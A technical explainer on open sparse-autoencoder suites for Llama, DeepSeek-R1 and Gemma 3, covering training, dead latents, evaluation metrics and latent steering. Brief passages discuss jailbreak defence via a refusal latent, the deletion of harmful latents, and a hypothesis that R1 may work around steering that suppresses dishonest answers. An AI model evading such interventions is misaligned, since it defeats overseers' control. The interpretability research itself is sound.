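When columns can have any length, a latent's strength doesn't show how much it contributes. After training, the team therefore divided each column by its length and multiplied the matching encoder weights by that length. The second latent in the example then has a strength of 4 and a column of length 1, and the reconstruction is unchanged. The team also built the activation scaling into the weights, as Google did, so the published SAEs accept raw activations.

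The second change was meant to get latents firing earlier in training. With k fixed from the beginning, some latents did not fire until halfway through. A latent outside the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error does not update it. He and colleagues began with 4,096 active latents per token and reduced the number gradually to k over the first 10% of training, so at first one latent in eight was active in a 32K SAE and one in 32 in a 128K SAE. They compare this to raising the L1 penalty slowly in older SAEs and report that it improved convergence.

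After training, the team made a third change, replacing the TopK ranking with a threshold θ. TopK keeps k latents on every token and can drop a latent merely because others are stronger. With a threshold, each latent switches on or off regardless of the others. The team chose θ so that k latents are active on average. Suppose k = 2 and the latents score 9, 8, 7 and 1 on one token and 5, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 on another. TopK keeps 9 and 8 on the first token and 5 and 1 on the second. A threshold of 4 keeps 9, 8 and 7 on the first and only 5 on the second, which still averages two per token.

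The result works like a JumpReLU SAE, except that Fudan's θ only has to give the right average number of active features (L0), whereas Google learned its thresholds during training. In exchange, the Fudan team could fix the sparsity in advance instead of trying several penalties and measuring the resulting L0, as Google had to.

### Dead latents in the attention SAEs

Llama Scope omits the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues needed to revive dead latents, because dead latents were "rarely an issue" in its SAEs.

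In the Llama Scope model card, OpenMOSS, the Fudan research group behind the suite, advises against using the 128K SAEs on attention outputs, which make up 32 of the suite's 256 autoencoders, because many of their latents are inactive. The group had seen the same problem in GPT-2 small, and it occurred whether the SAE read the attention output before or after the heads were mixed. They suggested, but were not certain, that attention outputs may not contain many features, so a wider SAE has little left to split.

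Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on Llama Scope, evaluated the whole suite in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, using the original study's data and framework. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired over 10 million tokens. Every attention-output layer had many dead latents, as did the last two MLP layers.

Attention outputs also use the fewest directions. The team measured this with effective rank, which takes the formula for the effective number of latents in Gemma Scope's evaluation and applies it to perpendicular directions, using each direction's share of the activations' total spread. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, against about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 39% of directions in the attention output were enough to recover over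 99% of the loss caused by removing that output. The residual stream needed 97% of its directions to do the same.

This suggests how latents die. An SAE's decoder directions start out random, spread over all 4,096 dimensions. If the activations occupy only part of that space, a direction pointing mostly outside it gets low scores, rarely reaches the top k, and so has little chance to learn. Wang and colleagues tested this by moving the starting directions into the part of the space that the activations use:

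W_dec ← W_dec V Vᵀ

Each row of W_dec is one latent's direction, and V holds the leading directions of the activations. In three dimensions, if all activations lie in the plane of the first two axes, a starting direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0, 0). This initialization, together with a version of Adam for sparse gradients, cut the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an attention-output SAE with a million latents on Llama 3.1 8B.

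The experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation, because changing only the initialization reduces the number of dead latents. It also counts against the guess in the model card that attention outputs have few features to find, since better initialization improved reconstruction too. The published weights predate the fix, so the advice to avoid the wide attention SAEs still applies to them.

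### Evaluating the suite

He and colleagues measured L0, delta loss and a quantity that they call explained variance. Readers who want to set the last beside Gemma Scope's results need to check the formula:

EV = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

This formula compares the SAE's error with the error of always predicting zero, whereas FVU compares it with the error of always predicting the average activation. Predicting zero gives a much larger error when the average is far from zero. Suppose the activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1) in equal numbers. An SAE that always outputs their average, (10, 0), captures none of the variation between them, so its FVU is 1. But its squared error is 1 and the squared length of each activation is 101, so its explained variance is 99%. Subtracting a Llama Scope figure from 1 therefore does not give an FVU, and a high figure alone is little evidence of a good SAE. Delta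 loss is defined the same way in both suites, so it is safer to compare, provided the SAEs are at the same position in the model.

The team judged the latents' interpretability by hand and with an automated procedure. It also tested the SAEs on contexts longer than the 1,024-token training documents, and on Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model. Both tests address weaknesses that Google's team had found or suspected in Gemma Scope.

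The fixed threshold lets users run a similar check on their own text with little compute. The team set θ so that an average of k latents per token are active on SlimPajama text. If the average on, say, medical dialogues is far from k, the activations differ from those the SAE was trained on, and users have more reason to doubt the latents.

Training SAEs of two widths at every location let He and colleagues study what a wider SAE adds, a question Google's team had left open. Researchers can compare latents from different SAEs on the same activations by measuring how closely their decoder columns align. From the geometry of the latents, He and colleagues concluded that feature splitting leads to the discovery of new features as well as dividing old ones more finely. Given Delisle and Tan's results on retrained SAEs, however, a latent that exists only in the 128K SAE may be there partly by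 chance and not only because of the added width.

### Data and hardware compared with Google's

Llama Scope does not give the total number of training tokens, but the storage needed per token can be calculated. Each activation has 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, or 8 kibibytes. The four positions require four vectors per layer (the fourth is the transcoder's input), so 32 layers take exactly one mebibyte per token. Activations for a billion tokens would take almost a pebibyte. Activations for 8 billion tokens, the number Google used for most of its wider SAEs, would take about 7.5 pebibytes, compared with the 17 that Google stored for two models at 32 bits.

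Few universities can keep that much data on fast disks, and the team says its training code needs little disk traffic. The code drew activations from a buffer that it refilled and reshuffled at regular intervals.

Memory is the other constraint. A 128K SAE on this model has about 1.07 billion weights. Training stores four numbers for each one: the weight, its gradient, and two running averages kept by Adam. At 16 bits each, these take about 8.6 gigabytes before any data. A developer can give every chip a full copy of the SAE and a different batch, which is simple, but each chip must then hold all 8.6 gigabytes and exchange complete gradients with the others. Alternatively, each chip can hold a share of the latents, which saves memory. Lieberum and colleagues used the first method for their narrowest SAEs and the second for the rest, mostly on groups of eight TPUv3 chips. The Fudan team combined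 the two methods and reports that this greatly eased the memory bottleneck.

### Ending redundant training

He et al. describe the suite as a "common language" for interpretability researchers. Groups that use the same SAEs can check or extend each other's findings about a particular latent, which they can't do if each group trains its own. The weights are therefore free to use under the Apache 2.0 licence, the training and visualisation code is public, and the SAELens library can load the SAEs. On Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope* page, anyone can enter text and search for the latents it activates across all layers of the residual stream.

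Llama Scope let Wang and colleagues study dead latents in attention, MLP and residual-stream SAEs at every layer without first training the SAEs. Because the training data is public, they could also evaluate the SAEs on the same kind of text.

Redundant training continued, though. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page also lists SAEs for the same model from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, including some on MLP outputs with 262K latents. Goodfire trained its own too. Groups have good reasons to do this, since they may want a different width, text closer to their subject, or a newer training method. Faults in a shared set of SAEs also affect everyone who relies on it, and a second set is the easiest way to check whether a result depends on those faults.

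*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the main open suites, and Llama Scope is the only one in the paper's table that covers a single model. A shared reference for one 8B model is of limited help to researchers working on another model, even a closely related one.

### SAEs for the distilled DeepSeek-R1

One such relative is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of several smaller models that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in January 2025 alongside DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out long chains of thought before it answers. DeepSeek made it by training a Llama 8B model further on R1's outputs, a process called distillation. *ChatAD* (2026), which uses the distilled model to find anomalies in time series, describes it as Llama 3 with reasoning abilities transferred from larger models.

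People often call the distilled model "R1", but it is a different network. The full R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, according to *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026). The distilled model has eight billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Its activations have the same shape as Llama's, and their entries do not correspond to those of R1's activations, so an SAE trained on one model does not work on the other. R1 acquired its habits through reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers, while the distilled model learned by imitating the text that came out of that process. If a latent in the distilled model fires when the text goes back to check a step, that is evidence of how the distilled model represents checking, and R1 may represent it differently. Goodfire's *DeepSeek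 R1 SAE l37* makes the same distinction when it presents its SAEs for the full model as the first public ones for "a true reasoning model".

The distilled model is still useful because a single graphics card can run it. The Fudan group released SAEs for it in February 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* page. The files in OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* fall into three folders with the same budget of 800 million tokens and different mixes:

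- SlimPajama only;
- 400 million tokens each from SlimPajama and OpenR1-Math, a set of mathematics problems with worked reasoning;
- OpenR1-Math only.

The folders take up 103 gigabytes. An SAE with 32,768 latents on this model takes 1.07 gigabytes at 32 bits, so the total is consistent with one SAE for each of the 32 layers in each mix. Neuronpedia's settings for *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K* agree, describing a JumpReLU SAE with 32,768 latents on the residual stream. The training budget per SAE is a fifth of that for Google's narrowest SAEs.

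The SAEs trained on the three mixes differ only in their training data, so researchers can compare them to see which latents appear only when an SAE is trained on reasoning text. The group published no such comparison with the weights, and the repository's README is 31 bytes long, so users have to measure the quality of these SAEs themselves.

The automatic labels also need careful reading. On Neuronpedia, latent 867 of the maths-only SAE at layer 15 fires on about one token in 470. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled it "mathematical expressions or calculations involving variables and constants". But the texts on which the site collected the latent's activations also come from OpenR1-Math, where nearly everything involves mathematical expressions, so the label may be true without distinguishing this latent from thousands of others. Neuronpedia lists no score for the label.

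qresearch published a single SAE for the same model, at layer 19, with an L0 of 93. Runpod, a company that rents out graphics cards, donated the computing time. For a small group, one layer on sponsored hardware is a realistic project, and it is enough to find latents and steer with them. The training text was LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between people and earlier chatbots. Those conversations predate R1, so the SAE saw chat but little or none of the long reasoning that sets this model apart from Llama. The model card reports no reconstruction score.

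### Looking for reasoning latents

Researchers who study a reasoning model with an SAE usually want latents for reasoning. The standard way to find them is to run the model on reasoning text and on other text, then pick the latents that fire much more strongly on the reasoning text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, the researchers took the top 100 latents, found the words that activated each latent most, and inserted a few of those words into non-reasoning text. This activated 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated the latent and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not, and no candidate passed every test.

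They offer a reason why SAEs would favour such cues. Suppose an activation during reasoning has a component of length 3 along one direction, for a word like "wait" that recurs in every chain of thought. Another component, also of length 3, represents the content of the reasoning and is spread evenly over 100 directions, with 0.3 on each. If the decoder has a latent for each direction and the L1 penalty has a weight of 1, the best latent strengths are the original values minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. The latent for the cue then has a strength of 2.5 and the 100 latents for the content are all zero, although both components were equally large.

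Ma and colleagues present this as a simplified picture. A trained SAE could learn a separate direction for a common pattern of reasoning, which would preserve the content as well. Their tests also require a single latent to fire on reasoning in any wording and on nothing else. Reasoning spread over dozens of latents would fail all of them, even if the SAE as a whole had captured it.

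## Goodfire's autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1

Goodfire, a public benefit corporation that builds interpretability tools, trained SAEs on a single layer of each of two large models. Google and Fudan University had covered every layer of much smaller models, mostly in their base versions. In January 2025 Goodfire published an SAE for the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. In April 2025 it added two for the full DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The Fudan group had worked on a smaller model distilled from R1.

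| Model | Layer | L0 | Training text | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 19 | 91 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 10 January 2025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B chat | 50 | 121 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 10 January 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (general reasoning) | 37 | not on the model card | Goodfire's own reasoning set | April 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (mathematics) | 37 | not on the model card | OpenR1-Math | April 2025 |

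### From a hosted service to public weights

Goodfire began with a chat demo of an SAE for Llama 3 8B, released in September 2024, in which users could see which latents had influenced a reply and turn them up or down. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the method, which Goodfire later applied to the 70B model.

On 23 December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, a service that hosted Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B and let customers inspect and steer both models through an API (an interface for other programs). Early users included the Japanese company Rakuten and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Goodfire promised to publish the SAEs within weeks, and did so on 10 January 2025 with the post *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The "release" of the 70B SAE can therefore refer to either date. During the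 18 days between them, researchers could use it only through Ember.

Goodfire's Hugging Face page lists both Llama SAEs as last updated on 11 January 2025. Users of the 70B SAE must accept Meta's Llama 3.3 licence, whereas Google and Fudan released their suites under general open licences.

### Training on conversations

Goodfire trained the 70B SAE on the chat model's activations over LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same million conversations that qresearch used. The company had settled on this data while working on Llama 3 8B, when it found that SAEs trained on web text, or on a model without chat training, had many interesting latents that were less useful in conversations. It conjectures that many of the latents that shape a reply, such as those that set the style of the answer, fire on the special markers between speakers' turns, which web text lacks. Google, by contrast, left out the opening markers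 when it trained its Gemma 2 chat SAEs.

Goodfire also tried training on web text and instruction data along with the conversations. The latents became more varied, but far more of them were dead or rarely fired, and the readable ones seemed less suitable for steering. The company suspects that a latent becomes readable before it is accurate enough for steering. If so, spreading a fixed amount of data over more subjects would leave each latent undertrained.

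Training only on chat data still produced a wide range of latents. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* presents clusters for biomedical knowledge, physics, programming, cognitive biases, and the sounds and spelling of words. On Goodfire's map, latents for formatting markers and for boilerplate such as the model's knowledge cutoff date sat apart from the rest. Goodfire had not checked whether neighbouring latents in a cluster have different effects on the model, so the map is mainly evidence about which texts activate them.

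Goodfire's earlier SAE for the 8B model used the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty, and the company describes its method for the 70B model as broadly the same. It avoided TopK and JumpReLU because both seemed to produce some latents that fire on a very large share of tokens, and it did not want to delay its first product by investigating them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found that such latents made up a very small share of the total in their JumpReLU SAEs. The shrinkage from L1 is also less of a problem for a company that cares mainly about steering, because the user sets the latent's strength by hand.

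To judge how much of the model's computation an SAE preserves, the company used a measure that it calls fidelity:

fidelity = (loss with the SAE − normal loss) / (loss with the activation set to zero − normal loss)

Fidelity is the delta loss with the SAE divided by the increase in loss when the activation is set to zero, so 0 is a perfect score. Zeroing the activation can raise the loss so much that an SAE scores close to 0 even if it noticeably increases the loss. For example, if the normal loss is 1.0, and it rises to 1.2 with the SAE and to 11 with the activation zeroed, fidelity is 0.2/10, or 0.02. Goodfire reports having measured fidelity for the two Llama SAEs but gives only their L0 values, so users who need a delta loss must measure it themselves.

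Goodfire released one SAE width at one layer, which suits some uses better than others. In its experience, narrow, sparse SAEs near the middle of a model are best for steering. It expects classification to work better with wider SAEs at early or late layers, depending on the task. Someone classifying texts with Llama 3.3 70B's latents can't switch to a wider SAE or another layer, though a Gemma Scope user can.

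### Finding a latent and turning it up

Goodfire had Anthropic's Claude write the labels for its 8B SAE from examples in which a latent fired weakly as well as strongly. To score a label, a model used it to tell a text that activates the latent from one that does not. Goodfire added a harder test in which the model had to pick the true example out of four, with the other three taken from latents with similar labels. This checks whether a label distinguishes its latent from similar ones, which the correlation scores in earlier work did not do directly.

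The labels were weakest for some of the most important latents. Many influential latents fire on punctuation, special markers and other turning points in a reply, and Claude tended to describe the token instead of what the latent had stored about the preceding text. For example, a latent that fires on a full stop and makes the next sentence more formal might be labelled "full stops".

The 8B demonstration therefore also let users find latents by their effect. For each latent, Goodfire estimated how much a small increase would change the difference between the score of the next token the model had chosen and the average score of all possible tokens. A latent that raises all scores equally doesn't change this difference, so it has an estimated effect of zero. The company then added up these effects over all the positions in the text and showed the user the latents with the largest totals.

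Steering worked reliably on some of the resulting latents but had little or no effect on others that looked very similar. Goodfire suggests that the model may build some features over several layers, in which case steering with an SAE at one layer can change only the part already present there. This would limit any single-layer release.

The company also found "echo" latents, which activate on similar inputs. An L1 penalty does not prevent them, because it penalises two latents with a strength of 0.5 as much as one with a strength of 1. Strengthening a behaviour usually required only one of these latents. Preventing a behaviour often required pushing several below zero at once, possibly because later layers restore what a single change removes.

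Goodfire published one steering example for Llama 3.3 70B in detail. It asked the model about the Andromeda galaxy while raising a latent for pirate speech, then had Claude rate each reply from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and piratical. At a strength of 0.4 a few pirate expressions appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most facts were still correct, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1 many facts were wrong, and sizes and speeds were converted into nautical units. At 1.4 every factual claim was false, though Claude still gave the reply a high score.

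Goodfire acknowledges this flaw and suggests scoring factual accuracy separately. The same weakness may affect the evaluation for the January release, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored steered replies from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance to the task. A good steering score shows that the style changed and the text still made sense, but researchers need another test to check whether the model remains accurate.

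Goodfire presented two other applications with Ember. The first was a version of the model that amplifies a refusal latent when it detects a jailbreak pattern. The company says this made the model drastically more resistant to jailbreaks without making it slower, more expensive or less capable. The second classified the sentiment of financial texts with a decision tree on three latents of the 8B SAE ("partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion") and reached 75% accuracy. Goodfire gave no score for a simpler classifier on the same texts, so the result shows that the latents carry some information about sentiment, but not whether an SAE was the best way to get it.

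### The latents Goodfire removed

Before launching Ember, Goodfire deleted dead latents and those it considered harmful. This removed about 30% of the latents in the 8B SAE and about 3.5% in the 70B SAE. One surviving 70B latent has the index 65,279 on Neuronpedia, which suggests a total of at least 65,000, so 3.5% would be about 2,300 latents.

Goodfire did not count dead latents separately, so the two percentages are a poor measure of how much harmful material each SAE contained. If 28% of the latents in the 8B SAE were dead and 2% harmful, while 0.5% of those in the 70B SAE were dead and 3% harmful, the totals would match the published ones and the 70B SAE would have the larger harmful share. The figures only set an upper limit on the share of latents Goodfire judged harmful, which is 3.5% for the 70B SAE.

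The harmful latents came from the training conversations, and Goodfire reports that most of the harms involved graphic descriptions of crimes. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath lists the categories as harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours. He presents removing these latents as one of three safeguards. The others are filters on Ember users' inputs and the models' outputs, and case-by-case access for safety researchers who want to study the deleted latents.

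Goodfire's filtering was meant to avoid giving users ready-made controls for violent and explicit text. The company did not claim that the filtering prevented catastrophic misuse. It did not believe that publishing SAEs for current open models meaningfully affects risks such as biological weapons or mass persuasion, because the underlying models did not seem capable enough.

The filtering applies to the downloadable weights as well as the hosted service. Goodfire states on the model cards for both the 70B and the 8B SAE that it removed toxic features before release. The cards do not repeat the percentages or list the removed latents, but safety researchers can request them from the company.

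For safety research, a missing latent is weak evidence about the model. Someone who searches the public SAE for a latent about planning violence and finds none cannot tell whether the SAE never learned one, Llama 3.3 70B has no such feature, or Goodfire deleted it. Studies that use the 70B SAE to look for deception have the same problem, since "malicious behaviours" could cover some of what they are looking for.

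The second consequence concerns reconstruction. Goodfire describes an activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error:

x = x̂ + ε

When a user changes a latent, Goodfire changes the reconstruction x̂, adds the original error ε back and passes the sum to the next layer, so anything the SAE missed stays in the model. Suppose the activation (3,4) consists of a harmless latent at strength 3 along (1,0) and a harmful one at strength 4 along (0,1). If the harmful latent is deleted, the SAE reconstructs (3,0) and the error is (0,4). If the user then doubles the harmless latent, the model continues from (6,0) + (0,4) = (6,4), which still contains the harmful part. Deleting the latent therefore removes the user's control over it but doesn't change the model's behaviour. It also increases the SAE's error on toxic texts, where the deleted latents would have fired, so a delta loss measured on ordinary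 conversations will be too low for those texts.

The removal also makes it harder to suppress harmful behaviour. Goodfire found that preventing a behaviour often means pushing several echo latents down together, and the public SAE may lack some of these. The removal gives only modest protection against misuse, because a person who wants violent text from Llama can compute a steering vector from two sets of examples without using an SAE.

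McGrath considers auditing and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, among the most promising uses of Goodfire's technology. The deleted latents are some of the most valuable for that work. Access by request helps the researchers who get it, but anyone who wants to repeat their experiments must also ask for it, a dependence that public weights would otherwise avoid.

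### The end of the hosted service

In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its Llama posts that it had deprecated the demo interface and the API. By then it had moved on to larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE for that model.

Goodfire's Hugging Face page still lists the SAE weights for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, so a researcher with enough hardware can steer any of these models without the company's help. Auto Steer, an Ember feature that chose latents and steering strengths from a short description of the desired behaviour, was part of the hosted service, so users of the weights must choose both themselves.

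For people without such hardware, Neuronpedia began offering part of Goodfire's service before Goodfire ended it. Neuronpedia's 2025 *Fall Update* announced pages for the 70B SAE's latents, automatic labels, and an API that computes which latents fire on a user's text. Neuronpedia added steering on 22 November. The API accepts up to four prompts per request, each with at most 256 tokens, which is too few for long conversations or documents.

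Goodfire's model card still refers users to Ember's software kit for labels, but Neuronpedia wrote its own, which differ from Ember's. For example, it used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to label latent 65,279 "running large models". A paper that identifies a latent only by its Ember label is now hard to check, so it is better to give the latent's number and the file it came from.

Neuronpedia collected its examples for the 70B latents from 10,000 LMSYS prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens in all. A latent that fires once in a million tokens will have about one example. The sample also leaves out text from late in long conversations, so the lack of such examples on the site is not evidence that a latent is inactive there.

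### Two SAEs for the full DeepSeek-R1

Goodfire trained both of its R1 SAEs at layer 37. It trained the first on reasoning texts that it collected and published, and the second on mathematics problems from OpenR1-Math. According to Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, the company chose these texts to find the latents that R1 uses on difficult problems. As a result, neither SAE was trained on much ordinary conversation, which Goodfire had used to train its Llama SAEs.

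R1 uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, but all of them have to be available, so few independent researchers can run it. Goodfire therefore uploaded databases of the texts that most strongly activated each latent. Anyone with a laptop can look up a latent, read its examples and judge whether its description seems right.

Researchers could also compare the two SAEs without running the model. Both SAEs read the same layer of the same network, so their decoder directions are in the same space, and Goodfire's sample code loads the mathematics SAE on a CPU. Researchers could look for latents shared by both SAEs and for latents that appear only in the one trained on general reasoning, although some differences would come from random initialization.

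Testing a latent requires running R1. The databases show the texts where a latent fires most strongly, but not similar texts where it stays silent, or what happens when someone turns the latent up. For example, Goodfire found latents for backtracking, where R1 abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Top examples cannot show whether such a latent tracks the decision to backtrack or only the kind of verbal cue that activated most of the candidate latents Ma and colleagues tested.

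Goodfire first uploaded the wrong file for its logic SAE, apparently the general reasoning SAE, and replaced it on 17 April. Copies downloaded before then contain the wrong file.

### Steering after "Okay, so the user has asked…"

Goodfire normally starts steering a model at the first token of its reply. With R1, steering from the start of the chain of thought failed, and it worked only when begun after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…".

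In the published example, Goodfire asked R1 "What is 1024 times 2?" and strengthened a latent for division, aiming to make the model divide and answer 512 instead of 2,048. This worked at strengths of 5, 6 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Goodfire also found that attention sinks, tokens whose activations are far larger than usual, appeared towards the end of the opening phrase in R1, whereas in other models they appear at the very start of a reply. The company saw the set of active latents change sharply between the user's prompt and opening phrase, the rest of the reasoning, and the final answer.

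Goodfire concluded from this that R1 processes the opening phrase as if it were still part of the prompt. It attributes this to the reasoning texts DeepSeek used to train R1, in which such phrases were so common that they became a fixed preamble. More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,".

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a 2025 study of R1's reasoning, reports that in one stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used about 600,000 reasoning examples to train a fresh copy of the base model DeepSeek-V3. Many of these examples could plausibly have opened in much the same way. But the 95% figure describes R1's output, and Goodfire did not measure how often the phrase occurred in the training data. Goodfire also did not test the explanation by, for instance, forcing R1 to begin with an unusual sentence. If the phrase acts as part of the prompt because it is so familiar, steering should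 work from the first token of an unfamiliar opening.

Whether or not the explanation is correct, researchers who steer R1 should let it write its opening phrase before they intervene. They should also evaluate the SAE separately on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, since different latents are active in each. The late attention sinks also matter for FVU, because leaving out the first position, which worked for Llama 3.1 8B, would not exclude them.

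### Oversteering that restores the original behaviour

In Goodfire's experience, steering a latent too strongly makes a model mention the related concept, such as dogs, more and more often until its text stops making sense. The pirate example on Llama 3.3 70B at least partly fits this pattern, since at the highest strength the replies kept the pirate style but got facts wrong.

For some latents, steering changed R1's answers at moderate strengths, but at higher ones R1 answered as it had without steering. Its text became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire's example uses the question "What is the meaning of life?" and a latent it labelled "Answer Quickly", which shortens R1's thinking time. Of the strengths from 1 to 10, steering succeeded at 5, 6 and 7.

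A researcher who tries only one high strength on R1 could therefore conclude that a latent has no effect when a lower strength would have worked. It makes sense to test a range of strengths, including moderate ones, before dismissing a latent.

Goodfire's working hypothesis for the reversal is that when steering disturbs the activations too much, R1 implicitly recognises that it is confused, stops and corrects its course. Training for reasoning might encourage this, because reasoning models often abandon a failing approach, which suggests they have some internal signal of being stuck. Goodfire adds that if the effect is general, suppressing dishonest answers in reasoning models may need more sophisticated methods, because the models could work around the change.

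Goodfire describes these as early experiments and had not yet systematically investigated how often either effect occurs or what causes it. It saw the reversal on some latents but did not report what share.

The evidence for the hypothesis is even weaker. Goodfire had not seen the reversal in non-reasoning models, but the ones for which it had published steering results were Llama models, which differ from R1 in size and architecture as well as in training. Strong steering could, for example, cause the reversal by changing which experts R1 uses for a token, which has nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 would be a better comparison because it has the same architecture but lacks the reasoning training. If oversteering V3 also restored its normal behaviour, Goodfire's explanation would be much less plausible. If the reversal occurred only in R1, reasoning training would be the likely cause,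 but a further experiment would have to show that R1 detects the disturbance, for example by finding a latent that fires just before the original behaviour returns and checking whether blocking it keeps the steering effective.

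## Gemma Scope 2: every layer of Gemma 3 up to 27B

Goodfire trained SAEs on very large models, but only at a single layer. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released on 19 December 2025, covers every layer of Gemma 3, the family of open-weight models that followed Gemma 2, in all five sizes: 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Each size comes as a base model and a chat model, so the suite covers ten models. The first Gemma Scope covered only three of the 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B, and its chat SAEs covered only three layers of one model.

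### What the suite contains

In the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs at the same three sites per layer as before (attention output, MLP output and residual stream), plus transcoders for every MLP sublayer. They tried more widths and sparsity levels at four layers of each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. In the 62-layer 27B model these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53.

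| Type | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, three sites | every layer | 16K, 262K | 10, 100 |
| SAEs, three sites | four depths | 16K, 65K, 262K (residual stream also 1 million) | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoders | every layer | 16K, 262K | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders | four depths | 16K, 65K, 262K | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | four depths together | 65K, 262K, 524K, 1 million | 50, 150 |
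| Cross-layer transcoders (270M and 1B only) | all layers together | 262K, 524K | 50, 150 |

The team trained each transcoder in two versions, with and without a skip connection. The every-layer rows therefore total 744 SAEs and 496 transcoders for the 27B base model, and the same number for the chat model. At the four depths, the team also trained one combination of width and L0 with different random seeds. Researchers can use these to check whether a latent reappears after retraining. Delisle and Tan had to train their own SAEs for this test.

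Google DeepMind reports in its release post, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), that it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over one trillion parameters. The first suite needed about 20 pebibytes, so storage grew roughly fivefold. Most of the parameters come from the wide SAEs on the large models. An activation in Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers, so one residual-stream SAE of width 262K has about 2.8 billion weights. Two of these at each of 62 layers come to about 350 billion.

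### Choosing the sparsity in advance

For the first suite, the team picked a penalty weight λ and found out after training what L0 it produced. For Gemma Scope 2 they chose a target L0, written L*, and penalised the squared distance from it:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (2/L*) (L0 − L*)²

Each additional active latent adds a penalty of approximately 4λ(L0 − L*)/L*. With a target of 100, this is 4λ when 200 latents are active, 0.4λ at 110 and zero at 100. Below 100 it is negative, so training pushes the SAE to use more latents. McDougall and colleagues describe the penalty per additional latent at twice the target as roughly equal to that of the older linear penalty, which is always λ. By their formula it is four times as large there, and the two are equal at 1.25 times the target.

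Because the pressure fades near the target, the gain in reconstruction from extra latents can hold L0 above it. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, had this problem when they used the same penalty to train a cross-layer transcoder, a single sparse model of all the MLPs, on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They aimed for 360 active latents per token and ended with 452, and 41% of the latents were dead, compared with about 3% in their TopK versions. They were proposing a rival method and tested one much larger kind of model, so the result doesn't show that Google DeepMind's single-layer SAEs miss their targets. The actual L0 is still worth checking, and it is in a configuration file next to each SAE's weights, according to *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's model card for the 4B chat model.

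### Latents that fire on too many tokens

The team also aimed to remove the small cluster of latents that fired on a very large share of tokens in the first suite's SAEs. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret.

L0 is the sum of the firing frequencies of all the latents. A latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to L0, as much as 5,000 latents that each fire once in 10,000 tokens, so the L0 penalty is the same in both cases. The JumpReLU method of estimating a slope for L0 also works for the frequency of a single latent, so McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty on high-frequency latents. With an aggressive version of this penalty, no latent in their residual-stream SAEs fired on more than 10% of tokens in a sample of 50,000 sequences.

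Whether this is an improvement depends on what the frequent latents were. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that most of them come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together. One would expect such pairs if the model tracks a quantity that can be positive or negative on any token, since a latent's strength cannot go below zero and the SAE needs one latent for each sign. The paper also found that retraining the SAE changes the individual latents but that together they span the same part of the activation space, so they are unlikely to be accidents of training.

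A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the team's earlier account of the method, raised a similar objection. If the frequent latents represent something present on most tokens, forcing the SAE to split it into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's own features. McDougall and colleagues show that the penalty removes these latents, but they don't show that the SAE describes the model better without them. A researcher looking for a property that is active on nearly every token may not find it as a single latent in this suite.

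### Matryoshka training and feature absorption

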